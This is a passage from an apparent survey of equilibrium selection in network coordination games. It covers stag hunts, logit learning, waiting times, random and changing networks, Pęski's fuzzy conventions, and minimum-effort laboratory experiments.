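
The proof relies on the fact that a hunter can switch to Stag without making a mistake only if at least three-quarters of their neighbours hunt stag, whereas a switch to Hare needs only a quarter to hunt hare. Switching everyone's action in a profile gives its mirror image. If a hare hunter can switch to Stag without a mistake in the original profile, then at least three-quarters of that hunter's neighbours hunt hare in the mirror image, so the same hunter, who now hunts stag, can switch to Hare without a mistake. Having more neighbours who hunt hare never makes this switch harder. Any sequence of moves that spreads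 Stag can therefore be matched by one that spreads Hare with no more mistakes.

Newton showed that this asymmetry can be checked one player at a time. If some hunters follow the logit rule and others make uniform mistakes, both rules are asymmetric towards Hare, so the whole process is too, and all-Hare is stochastically stable. This holds whether the hunters revise one at a time or independently at the same time. For some imitation rules, Newton instead requires the action to be both payoff-dominant and maximin, and neither action in the stag hunt is both.

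The result also covers players who anticipate their neighbours' next moves. In *Deep and shallow thinking in the long run*, Nax and Newton (2022) let some players respond to their neighbours' current actions, some to the best responses they expect from their neighbours, and so on to any depth. Two players who each expect the other to adapt can stay miscoordinated, because both keep their current action. The risk-dominant action still has the advantage when players make mistakes, and everyone playing it remains the most stable outcome on a network.

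Jackson and Watts pointed out in *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games* (2001) that uniform mistakes can make either convention stochastically stable on a star, a network whose only links connect one central player to everyone else. This is consistent with Pęski's theorem, which guarantees that the risk-dominant convention is stable on every network, but not that it is the only stable one. Uniqueness requires a further condition on the network.

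Suppose one hunter is at the centre and five are around the edge. A single mistake by the central hunter can move the group from all-Stag to all-Hare, or the other way. If all hunt stag and the centre switches to Hare by mistake, Hare becomes the best response for each of the others. Once two of them have switched, Hare is also best for the centre, and the group moves to all-Hare. If all hunt hare and the centre switches to Stag by mistake, the others have a reason to follow, but four of them must do so before Stag is best for the centre.

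The moves are not equally likely to succeed, because the central hunter may revise too soon and switch back. If one of the six hunters, chosen at random, revises each time, a mistake by the central hunter moves the group from all-Stag to all-Hare with probability 2/3, and from all-Hare to all-Stag with probability 1/3. As mistakes become rare, the share of time the hunters spend at all-Hare therefore approaches two-thirds, and the share at all-Stag approaches one-third.

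Logit learning with summed payoffs clearly selects all-Hare on the same star. The hunters must lose a total of at least 12 through mistakes to get from all-Hare to all-Stag, but only 2 to go the other way. A mistake by the central hunter loses payoff with five partners, so the logit rule makes it rarer. With uniform mistakes, the central hunter is as likely to deviate from a convention as anyone else.

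The gap between the two conventions can also close for reasons other than a single influential player. *Contagion, network cohesion and long run stability in evolutionary games* finds that in networks through which an action can spread by best responses, the diameter (the largest distance between any two players) determines when selection is unique.

### Players with different costs

The maximiser is uniform because everyone has the same θ. Suppose instead that player i has a fixed cost cᵢ of adopting and still gets 1 for each adopting neighbour. The game still has an exact potential, which is the number of links between adopters minus the sum of their costs. But at the maximiser, some players may now adopt while others don't.

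The two triangles from the earlier example are joined by a single link. Adopting costs each player 0.5 in the first triangle and 1.5 in the second.

| Who adopts | Links between adopters | Total cost | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First triangle | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second triangle | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Everyone | 7 | 6 | 1 |

Every row except the third is an equilibrium, and the split in the second row maximises the potential. If everyone in the second triangle also adopted, their four links would add 4 to the potential, but their costs would subtract 4.5. With a second link between the triangles, everyone adopting would maximise the potential instead, because its potential would rise to 2 while that of the split stayed at 1.5.

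Matthew Leister, Yves Zenou and Junjie Zhou (2022) studied adoption on networks as a global game in which players are unsure how valuable the technology is. As the noise in the players' information vanishes, the network divides into what they call coordination sets. All members of a set start adopting at the same value of the technology, even if their costs and positions differ.

Let v be an extra benefit that every adopter receives. Adoption by the first triangle adds 1.5 + 3v to the potential, so the triangle adopts once this is positive, and its cutoff is −1/2. Once the first triangle has adopted, adoption by the second adds 4 − 4.5 + 3v, so its cutoff is 1/6. The triangles are therefore separate coordination sets. With four links between them instead of one, all six players would share a cutoff of −2/3, because adopting together would raise the potential at a lower v than adoption by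 the first triangle alone.

A policy aimed at one player affects everyone in that player's set but may not affect players outside it. If a government pays 0.3 towards one player's cost in the second triangle, the cutoff there falls by 0.1 for all three players. The first triangle's cutoff stays at −1/2, because its members already adopt at values of v where the second triangle does not.

### How long the wait can be

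A population may stay at an equilibrium other than the potential maximiser for so long that its eventual departure hardly matters. Glenn Ellison raised this objection in 1993. He found that history largely determines play over any realistic horizon when a large population has everyone interacting with everyone. But when players interact with a few neighbours, evolution towards the risk-dominant action can be fast.

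Suppose 100 hunters all start with Stag, revise one at a time and make a mistake once in 100 revisions. A round is 100 revisions, or one per hunter on average. If each hunter plays against all the others, 25 mistakes must be in place at the same time to overturn all-Stag, and this takes more than 10²⁵ rounds on average.

On a ring, each hunter plays only with the two next to them. One mistaken hare hunter makes Hare the best response for both neighbours. With probability 2/3, a neighbour revises before the mistaken hunter does, and then neither of them has a reason to return to Stag. Hare spreads outwards by best responses, and about half of the ring hunts hare after roughly ten rounds. A longer ring takes no more rounds, because mistakes start new clusters in more places.

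The potential explains the difference under the logit rule. When β is large, the expected wait is roughly exp(β × D), where D is the furthest the potential must fall on the easiest route from the old convention to the new one. Suppose θ is 1/4 and nobody has adopted yet. On a ring, the first adopter lowers the potential by 1/2 and a second adopter next to the first restores it, so D is 1/2 however long the ring is. When 100 players are all linked to one another, the potential keeps falling until 25 of them have adopted, and D is about 319. Averaging payoffs over neighbours, instead of summing them, reduces D to 1/4 on the ring and 3.2 in the fully linked population, where it still grows by about 1 for every 32 additional players.

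Andrea Montanari and Amin Saberi (2010) extended this reasoning to general networks. Each order in which the players could adopt has a largest fall in potential along the way, and the easiest route is the order for which this fall is smallest. Links between adopters and non-adopters lower the potential, so the fall is small if a group of adopters can grow without having many links to outsiders. Montanari and Saberi found that innovations spread quickly on networks where most links are local, such as those based on geographical closeness, and much more slowly on well-connected networks with many long-range links. Long-range links carry diseases to new places because one contact can be enough to infect someone, but one distant contact gives little encouragement to a person who needs several neighbours to adopt first.

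With summed payoffs, extra links therefore raise the long-run probability of the maximiser at a given precision, but the players can take much longer to reach it. An engineer who can start a system near the maximiser may want more links, while someone hoping a better standard will displace an old one may prefer tight local groups.

These waiting-time estimates assume that mistakes are rare. In 2014, Gabriel Kreindler and Peyton Young showed that adoption can be fast even on networks without local clusters if players make enough mistakes. In one of their examples, players follow the logit rule, make mistakes at least 5 per cent of the time at the old convention, and gain at least 150 per cent more from coordinating on the innovation than on the old convention. The innovation then spreads widely in fewer than 80 revision periods on average, however large the network. In 2020, Itai Arieli and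 colleagues derived a bound that also allows players to have different numbers of neighbours.

The stag hunt meets the condition on payoffs, since its deviation losses of 3 and 1 amount to a gain of 200 per cent. Suppose a large, well-mixed population starts at all-Stag and follows the logit rule with average payoffs, and 10 per cent of its members now hunt hare. If hunters at all-Stag make mistakes 5 per cent of the time, the next hunter to revise chooses Hare with probability 0.15, so the share of hare hunters grows. If they make mistakes only 1 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.06, and the share falls back. With the 5 per cent rate, the population can therefore leave all-Stag without a rare coincidence of mistakes. Once it reaches all-Hare, hunters abandon Hare less than once in a thousand revisions, because they lose three times as much by deviating there as at all-Stag.

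Memory, too, can keep a population at its starting point. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in network coordination games* (Guo, 2023) studies players whose liking for each action builds up from past payoffs. If they choose inaccurately or forget quickly, they all come to favour the risk-dominant action wherever they start. If they choose accurately or remember for a long time, and failing to coordinate does not reduce their payoffs too much, they can stay close to any equilibrium of the network game.

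Fast adoption is harder when the two conventions have similar potentials. Suppose θ is 0.45 in a large, well-mixed population that follows the logit rule. Adoption spreads quickly by itself only if players who see no adopters still adopt at least about 8 per cent of the time. At that level of noise, around 7 per cent of the population are not adopting at any moment after the innovation has taken over. With less noise, the population stays near its starting point for a time that grows exponentially with its size.

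## Selection on random and changing networks

On a fixed graph, the potential ranks the equilibria regardless of how the graph formed. Randomness in the graph's formation still affects which equilibria exist besides the potential maximiser and how hard they are to leave. If people make and lose contacts while they play, the process selects a network along with the actions. If tastes differ, some people may adopt at the maximiser while others do not.

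### A network drawn once

In a random regular graph, everyone has the same number of neighbours, chosen at random. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) studies adoption on large graphs of this kind with four neighbours per player. Player i adopts if the share of adopting neighbours is at least θᵢ, and the thresholds are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The potential is the number of links between adopters minus the sum of 4θᵢ over the adopters.

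When thresholds vary little (small σ), the maximiser switches abruptly from almost everyone adopting to almost nobody adopting as μ rises past 0.5. The cutoff is at 0.5 because swapping the two actions and replacing every θᵢ with 1 − θᵢ leaves all differences in potential unchanged, so a population with mean threshold μ is the mirror image of one with mean 1 − μ. When thresholds vary a lot, the maximiser changes gradually as μ rises.

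An outcome can remain an equilibrium after it stops being the maximiser. Suppose every threshold is 0.35. The potential is then 0 if nobody adopts and 0.6 per player if everyone does. But short loops are rare in a large random graph, so a small connected group of m adopters usually has only m − 1 links among its members. Its potential is

m − 1 − 1.4m = −1 − 0.4m.

Each new adopter lowers the potential by 0.4 until adopters make up a sizeable fraction of the population and new ones have several neighbours who already adopt. The total fall in potential is therefore proportional to the number of players, and under logit learning the expected wait grows exponentially with that number. In Dall'Asta's calculations, the outcome without adopters remains a local maximum until the threshold falls to 1/4, where a player will adopt if just one neighbour does.

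Many partial equilibria also exist. Ten players linked in a ring can all adopt, because half of each player's neighbours do. Someone next to the ring usually has only one adopter among their four neighbours and stays out. The ring's potential is 10 − 14 = −4, lower than when nobody adopts. Dall'Asta estimates that the number of partial equilibria grows exponentially with the size of the graph. Players who only switch to best responses get stuck in one of them if few people adopt at the start, but everyone adopts if the starting share is high enough. Players who respond to the average of their neighbours' past actions can also get stuck, especially if they put a lot of weight on their initial beliefs.

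Some variety in thresholds makes escape easier. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.32, a small disturbance does not set off a cascade of adoption, but players can still leave the low-adoption outcome through a series of neighbouring equilibria with rising potential. Logit learning therefore escapes it even in a large population. At μ = 0.45, Dall'Asta found no such route. These results come from statistical-physics methods that treat the graph as if it had no short loops. Such methods usually give good approximations on large random graphs, but they do not prove the results.

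On networks, as in well-mixed populations, the learning rule affects which equilibrium players reach. Raducha and San Miguel (2021), in *Coordination and equilibrium selection in games*, simulated coordination games on random regular graphs, with each player equally likely to start on either action. Players who chose best responses favoured the risk-dominant action. Players who copied their most successful neighbour could settle on the payoff-dominant action, but only if they had few enough neighbours.

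### Links that form and break during play

Staudigl (2010), in *Potential games in volatile environments*, a working paper for an article published in 2011, lets the network change along with the actions. Linked players play a two-player game in which both always receive the same payoff, u, which depends on their actions. With β as the precision of the logit rule, three kinds of event happen at random times:

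| Event | How often it happens |
|---|---|
| A player revises their action by the logit rule, adding up payoffs over current neighbours | At the same rate for every player |
| Two unlinked players form a link | At rate 2exp(βu), where u is what the link would pay each of them now |
| A link breaks | At rate ξ, whatever the link pays |

The rate ξ measures how volatile the environment is. Contacts break for outside reasons, but people replace valuable ones faster.

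The long-run distribution again follows from detailed balance. A link forms at rate 2exp(βu) and breaks at rate ξ, so a state with the link must be 2exp(βu)/ξ times as likely as the same state without it. For a change of action, the ratio must be exp(β × gain), as before. Let P be the sum of u over all links. Since linked players share the same payoff, P changes by exactly the player's gain. Both requirements hold if the long-run probability of an action profile a and a network g is proportional to

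(2/ξ)^(number of links in g) × exp(βP(a, g)).

Once the actions are given, this formula treats each pair of players separately. The probability that two players are linked is

2exp(βu) / (2exp(βu) + ξ),

independently of all other pairs. The result is an inhomogeneous random graph, one in which the chance of a link depends on the characteristics of the two players, in this case their actions. One of Staudigl's examples has 80 players choosing A and 20 choosing B. A link pays 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and 0 otherwise, and ξ is 70. The formula gives these link probabilities:

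| Pair | β = 2 | β = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose A | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Both choose B | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| One of each | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A player who chooses A has about 73 neighbours on average at the higher precision and 14 at the lower. In both cases nearly all of these neighbours also choose A, so players mostly meet others who make the same choice.

Adding up the probabilities over all possible networks gives the long-run probability of an action profile, which is proportional to the product, over all pairs of players, of

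1 + (2/ξ)exp(βu).

When β is large and u is positive, this factor is close to a constant times exp(βu). The actions are then distributed almost as if everyone were permanently linked to everyone else. If u is negative, the factor is close to 1, and the pair has almost no influence on the outcome.

As β grows, the process concentrates on the states that maximise P over actions and networks together. In the example, everyone chooses A and every pair is linked. If each link also reduced each linked player's payoff by more than 3, the maximisers would be the states with no links, whatever actions the players chose.

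Staudigl points out that the selected state is efficient, because P is half the sum of everyone's payoffs. This depends on linked players always receiving the same payoff, which they don't in the stag hunt, so its potential differs from its payoffs. If hunters formed links at a rate that depended on a pair's potential, the formula would apply and the selected state would be all-Hare. The efficiency result therefore gives no reason to think that hunters who change partners freely would end up hunting stag.

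The selection also depends on how quickly players replace lost links. Staudigl sketches a variant in which each player looks for new links at a constant rate, though the choice of partner still depends on payoffs. Suppose everyone is choosing A. A player who loses all their links by chance has no reason to prefer either action, and may switch to B. If the same happens to another player, the two can link up and keep choosing B. None of these steps requires a mistake, so every state in which linked players choose the same action is stochastically stable, including those with separate A and B groups. In the original model, valuable links form ever faster as β grows, so players are rarely alone long enough for this to happen.

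Such coexistence appears in a simulation in Staudigl's thesis, *Co-evolutionary dynamics of networks and play* (2009). Each of 250 players copies the most common action among their neighbours and usually accepts a new contact only if that person acts the same way. When links break slowly, two large groups form, one for each action. Faster breaking makes the network sparse and lowers average payoffs, mainly because players have fewer contacts, since most linked pairs still coordinate.

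Berninghaus and Haller (2010), in *Local Interaction on Random Graphs*, study a network that changes at random every period, regardless of what the players do. Players choose best responses to their new neighbours' last actions. If the network is always a circle in a new random order and all players revise at once, the risk-dominant action spreads to everyone as long as one player starts with it. On a fixed circle with an even number of players, they could instead alternate forever between two patterns.

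The result is different if each possible link exists independently with a fixed probability. Everyone eventually chooses the same action, but it need not be the risk-dominant one. If only a limited number of players start with the risk-dominant action, the probability that the other action takes over approaches 1 as the population grows. Reshuffling contacts can break up a harmful cycle, but it can also scatter the cluster needed for a new action to spread. Players in this model make no mistakes that could reintroduce an action that has died out.

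Staudigl later allowed players to have different preferences in *Co-evolutionary dynamics and Bayesian interaction games* (2013). The paper again derives the exact long-run distribution for potential games, along with the random graph and the stochastically stable states. The 2010 working paper of the same title gives sufficient conditions for the process to select potential maximisers when players choose both actions and links by log-linear rules.

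### When tastes differ

If some people like an action more than others do, a population may settle into a stable mixture of actions instead of a uniform convention. Neary and Newton (2017), in *Heterogeneity in preferences and behavior in threshold models*, study logit learning on fixed graphs with such players. They look for autonomous groups, meaning groups whose behaviour is determined by the potential largely independently of outsiders. For one class of graphs, they show that when the graph is large enough, differences in preferred actions nearly always lead to differences in behaviour, however strong or weak the preferences are.

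*Random utility coordination games on networks* (Pęski, 2025) predicts how large each part of the mixture will be. People's thresholds are again independent draws from one distribution, which can now have any shape. The main example is mask-wearing after the Covid pandemic, where some people wear a mask whatever others do, some never wear one, and the rest are influenced by those around them.

In what Pęski calls a fuzzy convention x, almost everyone with a threshold below x adopts and almost everyone with a threshold above x does not. People behave differently, but they all apply the same rule and see roughly the same share of adopters around them. For this to be an equilibrium, the share of people with thresholds below x must be about x. Several values of x may satisfy this condition.

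To choose among them, line people up by threshold, lowest first, and let T(y) be the threshold of the person at position y, where y runs from 0 to 1. The RU-dominant outcome x\* (RU stands for "random utility") is the value of x that maximises

∫₀ˣ (y − T(y)) dy.

In a large population, the running total of gains from earlier sections becomes an integral. If everyone interacts with everyone and people adopt in order, a share y has already adopted when the person at position y decides, so that person's gain per neighbour is y − T(y), where T(y) is their threshold. Integrating this gain from 0 to x gives the total when a share x has adopted. If everyone has the same threshold θ, the total is x²/2 − θx, which is highest at x = 1 if θ is below 1/2 and at x = 0 if θ is above 1/2, consistent with risk dominance.

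In Pęski's numerical example, 30 per cent of people always adopt and 30 per cent never do. The other 40 per cent all have the same threshold, which is 0.55 in one version and 0.40 in the other. Both versions have stable equilibria with 30 per cent and 70 per cent adoption. Counting the first group's threshold as 0 and the second group's as 1, the integral takes these values:

| Share adopting | Middle group's threshold is 0.55 | Middle group's threshold is 0.40 |
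|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 0.7 | 0.025 | 0.085 |
| 1 | −0.020 | 0.040 |

With the higher threshold, the integral falls by 0.02 as adoption goes from 30 to 70 per cent, so the RU-dominant outcome is 30 per cent adoption. With the lower threshold it rises by 0.04, which makes 70 per cent adoption RU-dominant instead.

Only the middle group's decision differs between the two equilibria. As its members switch in turn, the share of adopters rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and averages 0.5, so their total gain is positive if their threshold is below 0.5. This cutoff would move if the committed groups differed in size. If 20 per cent always adopted and 40 per cent never did, the share would rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the middle group's threshold would have to be below 0.4 for its total gain to be positive.

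### Why the maximiser hardly depends on the network

The integral is the potential per player and neighbour in a large population where everyone interacts with everyone. On other networks, the potential also depends on who is linked to whom. Pęski nevertheless proved that on any sufficiently large and fine network, the potential maximiser is very likely to be close to the fuzzy convention x\*, provided x\* is the only maximiser of the integral. A network is fine if no neighbour accounts for more than a small part of anyone's interactions. The theorem also assumes a limit on how many more connections one player can have than another, which rules out large star networks.

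The accepted manuscript of *Random Utility Coordination Games on Networks* (2024) sets out the proof. Let F(s) be the share of people with thresholds no higher than s. If everyone with a threshold up to s adopts, the potential per player and neighbour is approximately

W(s) = F(s)²/2 − ∫₀ˢ t dF(t).

The first term comes from links between adopters and the second from their costs. Since thresholds are independent of the network, the share of links that join two adopters is about F(s)², whatever the network looks like. In the example with a threshold of 0.55, W(0.7) is 0.49/2 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.025, as in the table. W is highest at x\*.

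In any other equilibrium, player i sees a share sᵢ of neighbours adopting, which may vary across the network, and adopts if their own threshold is below sᵢ. A link between players i and j contributes about F(sᵢ)F(sⱼ) to the potential, and this product is at most the average of F(sᵢ)² and F(sⱼ)². The total potential is therefore at most the sum of dᵢW(sᵢ), where dᵢ is the number of player i's neighbours, and each term is at most dᵢW(x\*). If many players behave differently from the convention x\*, the total potential is clearly below the convention's, so their profile cannot be the maximiser.

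The inequality holds because links between a high-adoption district and a low-adoption one more often join adopters to non-adopters, and these mixed links lower the potential. A network can make such a division stable, but the division's potential cannot exceed that of the best uniform rule.

The hardest step is to show that the approximation holds. The law of large numbers covers an action profile fixed before the thresholds are drawn, but an equilibrium depends on the thresholds, so the approximation must hold for all 2ᴺ profiles of the N players at once. Pęski solves this by looking at the neighbourhood shares sᵢ instead of the actions. Each share is an average over many people, so the possible lists of shares vary much less than the possible action profiles. On a fine network, the chance of a bad approximation falls faster than the number of distinct cases grows.

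### When it is the only equilibrium

x\* is an equilibrium on all these networks because it maximises the potential, but this doesn't rule out other equilibria. Pęski (2021), in *Fuzzy Conventions*, had already noted that the average behaviour possible in equilibrium typically depends on the network. The extreme case is a population of several large groups, where everyone is linked to all the others in their group and to nobody outside it. In the example, each group can settle at either 30 or 70 per cent. If two of eight equal groups settle at 30 and six at 70, 60 per cent of the population adopts, and other splits give other averages.

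Pęski simulated the example on two connected networks, each with about 60,000 people who had around 120 neighbours on average. One was a random graph, and the other was a "city" in which people live on a grid and interact with everyone in an 11-by-11 square around them. For each draw of the thresholds, Pęski found the highest equilibrium by starting with everyone adopting and letting people switch to best responses until nobody wanted to change. The same process starting with nobody adopting gives the lowest equilibrium, and all other equilibria lie between these two.

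| Network | Middle threshold | Lowest equilibrium | Highest equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random graph | 0.55 | About 30% | About 70% |
| Random graph | 0.40 | About 30% | About 70% |
| City | 0.55 | About 30% | About 30% in most draws |
| City | 0.40 | About 70% | About 70% |

On the random graph, each person's neighbours are like a random sample of the whole population. If 30 per cent of people adopt, only about 1 per cent of those with 120 neighbours will see 40 per cent or more of their neighbours adopting. The few who switch are scattered across the network, so they barely change what anyone else sees, and adoption stays near 30 per cent. The potential maximiser is one of two stable outcomes, and if people play best responses, where they start determines which one they reach. Logit learning would eventually favour the maximiser, but this can take an extremely long time, as in other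 well-mixed populations.

In the city, neighbours have many neighbours in common, so a chance concentration of committed adopters can tip a whole district. Suppose a district with 70 per cent adoption borders one with 30 per cent. People at a straight border have about half their neighbours in each district, so about 50 per cent of their neighbours adopt. With a threshold of 0.40, members of the middle group just outside the high-adoption district adopt and the border moves outwards, while with a threshold of 0.55, those just inside stop adopting and the border moves inwards. The RU-dominant outcome spreads in both cases.

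For other threshold distributions the border is a gradual slope, but the same comparison determines its direction. Pęski considers a slope that has stopped moving and adds up the conditions for people along it to stay as they are. Each pair of places appears in the sum once from each side, so the pattern of interactions cancels out. If the slope stopped before the RU-dominant outcome had taken over, the sum would imply that the outcome ahead of it gives an equally high integral, which contradicts the assumption that x\* is the only maximiser.

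To spread by best responses, an action also needs a place to start and a way past people who resist it. For x\* between 0 and 1, Pęski's theorem assumes that some people always adopt and others never do, so a large enough city will contain clusters from which either action can spread. But chance also creates clusters of people who resist. On a line, one such cluster can stop the spread completely, so the result does not extend to rings like the one on which Hare overtook Stag. In two dimensions, the spread can usually go round the cluster. Pęski proved that in a sufficiently large city where people have enough neighbours, every equilibrium is very likely to be close to x\*. The simulated city was finite, and in a minority of draws with a threshold of 0.55, the highest equilibrium was not near 30 per cent.

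If people in such a city keep switching to best responses, they can only stop near x\*, so selection there does not depend on rare mistakes.

### Predicting behaviour on an unknown network

An analyst may know how thresholds are distributed but not who interacts with whom. Pęski adapts Kajii and Morris's idea of robustness to this situation. A prediction specifies how likely a person with each threshold is to adopt, without reference to the network. It is robust if every sufficiently fine network is very likely to have an equilibrium in which almost everyone behaves as predicted.

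The fuzzy convention x\* is the only robust prediction, because the potential maximiser is close to it on every such network and the city rules out all alternatives. With a middle threshold of 0.40, the random graph has an equilibrium with about 30 per cent adoption, but a large enough city almost certainly has no such equilibrium. Both networks have an equilibrium with about 70 per cent adoption, so that prediction is safe in the sense that it describes an equilibrium on either network, although people on the random graph may still be at the 30 per cent one.

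The guarantee does not cover networks where people have only a few contacts, such as the random graphs with four neighbours, and Pęski leaves open how the results extend to them. The guarantee also assumes that a person's threshold is unrelated to where they live. If people with similar tastes live near each other, the potential maximiser can differ between districts, as it did between the two linked triangles whose members had different costs.

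## Laboratory tests in coordination games

Most laboratory evidence on potential maximisers comes from the minimum-effort game, in which the member who works least determines how much the team produces. The game is a good test because the outcome that is best for everyone is an equilibrium, but the potential maximiser is often the worst equilibrium.

### The minimum-effort game and its potential

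Suppose n players choose efforts e₁, …, eₙ, and player i gets

a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × eᵢ.

Here a is the benefit from each unit of the group's lowest effort and b is the cost of each unit of one's own effort, with a greater than b. Any profile in which everyone chooses the same effort is a strict equilibrium, because a player who chooses more effort than the rest loses b per extra unit and gains nothing, while one who chooses less saves b per unit but loses a. At a common effort e each player gets (a − b)e, so everyone prefers the equilibria with higher effort.

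The game has the exact potential

P = a × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − b × (e₁ + … + eₙ).

When one player changes effort, the other players' costs stay the same, so P changes by exactly that player's gain. P can be highest only if all efforts are equal, because cutting an effort that is above the minimum saves its cost and leaves the benefit unchanged. At a common effort e, the potential is

(a − nb)e.

The potential is greatest when all players choose the highest possible effort if a > nb, or the lowest if a < nb. If a = nb, every common effort level maximises the potential.

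The potential includes the shared benefit once but the costs of all n players. The players' total payoff includes the benefit n times, so the potential can fall while everyone becomes better off. The stag hunt is the two-player version with a = 4, b = 3 and two effort levels. Since 4 is less than 2 × 3, low effort, or Hare, has the higher potential.

### Large groups and pairs

The best-known experiment is in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). In each round, students chose a whole-number effort from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own effort. Each student earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and 70 cents if all chose 1. A student who chose 7 when another member chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

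The table compares the potential's predictions with the results from Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991).

| Group | a | nb | Predicted effort | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 students | $0.20 | $1.40 to $1.60 | 1 | 72% reached 1 within ten rounds |
| 14 to 16 students, free effort | $0.20 | 0 | 7 | 96% reached 7 by the fifth round |
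| Two students, same partner throughout | $0.20 | $0.20 | None (tie) | 90% reached 7 within seven rounds |
| Two students, new partner each round | $0.20 | $0.20 | None (tie) | No clear trend |

Efforts in the large groups were widely spread at first and then fell quickly. Many of the students then played a version in which effort was free, and nearly all of them chose 7. When the experimenters brought the cost back, 84 per cent were choosing effort 1 within five rounds, even though they had just coordinated on the best outcome.

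Both large-group predictions were right, but the experiment used costs far from the point where the prediction changes. With 15 players, that point is 1.33 cents per unit, and the experiment used 10 cents and zero. Other theories make the same two predictions. Crawford points out that universal high effort is fragile in a large group because if a single player drops to 1, the best effort for everyone else is also 1. That argument applies to any positive cost. At a cost of 1 cent, the two accounts would disagree, because the potential would be highest when everyone chooses 7.

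The results for pairs are harder to interpret. Students who kept the same partner could choose a high effort in the hope that their partner would raise theirs in later rounds, a motive that the one-round game and its potential leave out. Students who changed partners had little reason to do this, and their efforts drifted without settling, as one might expect when the potential ranks all the equilibria equally.

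Monderer and Shapley found that the large-group results matched the potential's maximisers, though they allowed that the match might be a coincidence. A separate 1994 experiment by Marc Knez and Colin Camerer also fits. With a cost equal to half the benefit, coordination got worse as groups grew, and the largest drop came between two players, where the equilibria tie in potential, and three, where low effort maximises it.

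In 1991 van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran a version of the game in which payoffs depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest. Each student in a group of nine earned more when the median was high and lost money for choosing an effort far from it. With few exceptions, groups converged on their first-round median. When all nine choose the same effort, five have to change before the median moves, whereas one person can lower a minimum. A rule that ranks equilibria by payoffs alone ignores the first round, which almost always determined the effort a group settled on.

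### Changing only the cost of effort

In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) had pairs of students each choose any effort from 110 to 170. Each student earned, in cents, the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own. The cost of effort, c, was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds, each with a new random partner.

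The equilibria are the same at both costs, and at either cost a player who is certain of the other's effort does best to match it. Theories in which players best-respond to the last effort they saw therefore predict no difference between the two costs. The potential maximiser does differ. Every common effort gives the same potential at c = 1/2, so the maximiser is 170 at the low cost and 110 at the high one.

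First-round efforts were similar at both costs, but by the fifth round they were clearly higher in the low-cost sessions. Over the last three rounds, average effort was 151, 166 and 159 in the low-cost sessions and 131, 112 and 135 in the high-cost ones. If cost had no effect, all three low-cost sessions would have higher averages than all three high-cost sessions only one time in twenty. In two further sessions of twenty rounds, efforts stopped moving towards 170 and 110 after the sixth or seventh round, so more time would probably not have brought them to those levels.

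Players who are unsure what their partner will do will also respond to the cost of effort even if they are not maximising a potential. Raising effort slightly above e increases a player's expected payoff only if the partner's effort is above e with probability greater than c. The first-round efforts were statistically hard to distinguish from a uniform distribution between 110 and 170. Against that distribution, the best effort is 155 when c is 1/4 and 125 when c is 3/4, already close to the final averages of 159 and 126. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the size of a possible loss matters, but weaker evidence that people maximise a potential.

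### Noise that does not vanish

Selection results about learning usually let mistakes become infinitely rare, but efforts in the laboratory stayed spread out. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Minimum-effort coordination games*, therefore kept the noise. Instead of a single effort, each player has a probability distribution over efforts, and these distributions together maximise the stochastic potential:

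expected potential + μ × total entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and μ sets how much weight the spread gets. The maximum is close to that of the ordinary potential when μ is close to zero, and players choose almost at random when μ is very large.

For two players, let f(e) be the density of efforts and F(e) the probability that the partner's effort is below e. A small increase in effort at e raises the minimum with probability 1 − F(e) and costs c, so the condition for a maximum is

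μf′(e) = f(e)(1 − F(e) − c).

This is the continuous version of the logit rule, with μ as the inverse of its precision. The density rises with effort wherever more effort would raise a player's expected payoff and falls where it would lower it. Anderson and colleagues proved that the minimum-effort game has only one such distribution and that a higher cost of effort shifts it towards lower efforts.

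The stochastic potential treats the players' choices as independent, which suits people who meet a new partner each round. If it allowed the choices to be correlated, its maximum would be the long-run distribution of logit learning. In *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, the same three economists describe a process that leads to the independent version. Players adjust their decisions towards higher payoffs, with normally distributed errors, and the process is stable in all potential games.

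Goeree and Holt estimated μ at 7.4 cents from the last three rounds of the two-player sessions. At that value, an effort that pays 7.4 cents less than another is about 37 per cent as likely to be chosen. They then used the same μ to predict behaviour in three-player games, including one in which each player earned the median effort minus their own cost.

| Game | Cost c | Efforts that maximise the potential | Average predicted with μ = 7.4 | Observed average |
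|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, minimum | 0.25 | All 170 | 154 | 159 |
| Two players, minimum | 0.75 | All 110 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, minimum | 0.10 | All 170 | 154 | About 170 |
| Three players, minimum | 0.50 | All 110 | 129 | Close to 129 |
| Three players, median | 0.10 | Two 170, one 110 | 150 | 157 |
| Three players, median | 0.40 | Two 170, one 110 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Three players, median | 0.60 | All 110 | 130 | 113 |

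The first two rows supplied the estimate, so they are not an independent test. In the other five, effort falls as cost rises, as predicted, but some groups settled at more extreme efforts than the model allows. In the three-player minimum game with low cost, everyone chose the highest effort from about the seventh round on, without variation. One high-cost pair session started with unusually low efforts and ended at 112. A model with constant noise and a single equilibrium cannot reproduce either kind of lock-in.

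The median game also shows a limit of the ordinary potential. At costs of 0.1 and 0.4, the potential is highest when two players choose 170 and one chooses 110, but randomly matched strangers have no way to decide who will choose 110.

When equilibria tie on the ordinary potential, the noisy version still makes a prediction. For two players with c = 1/2, it predicts that efforts will gather around the middle of the range as the noise shrinks. On the scale from 1 to 7 that is 4, so the noisy version does not explain the high efforts of the fixed pairs either.

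### Partners from the same group

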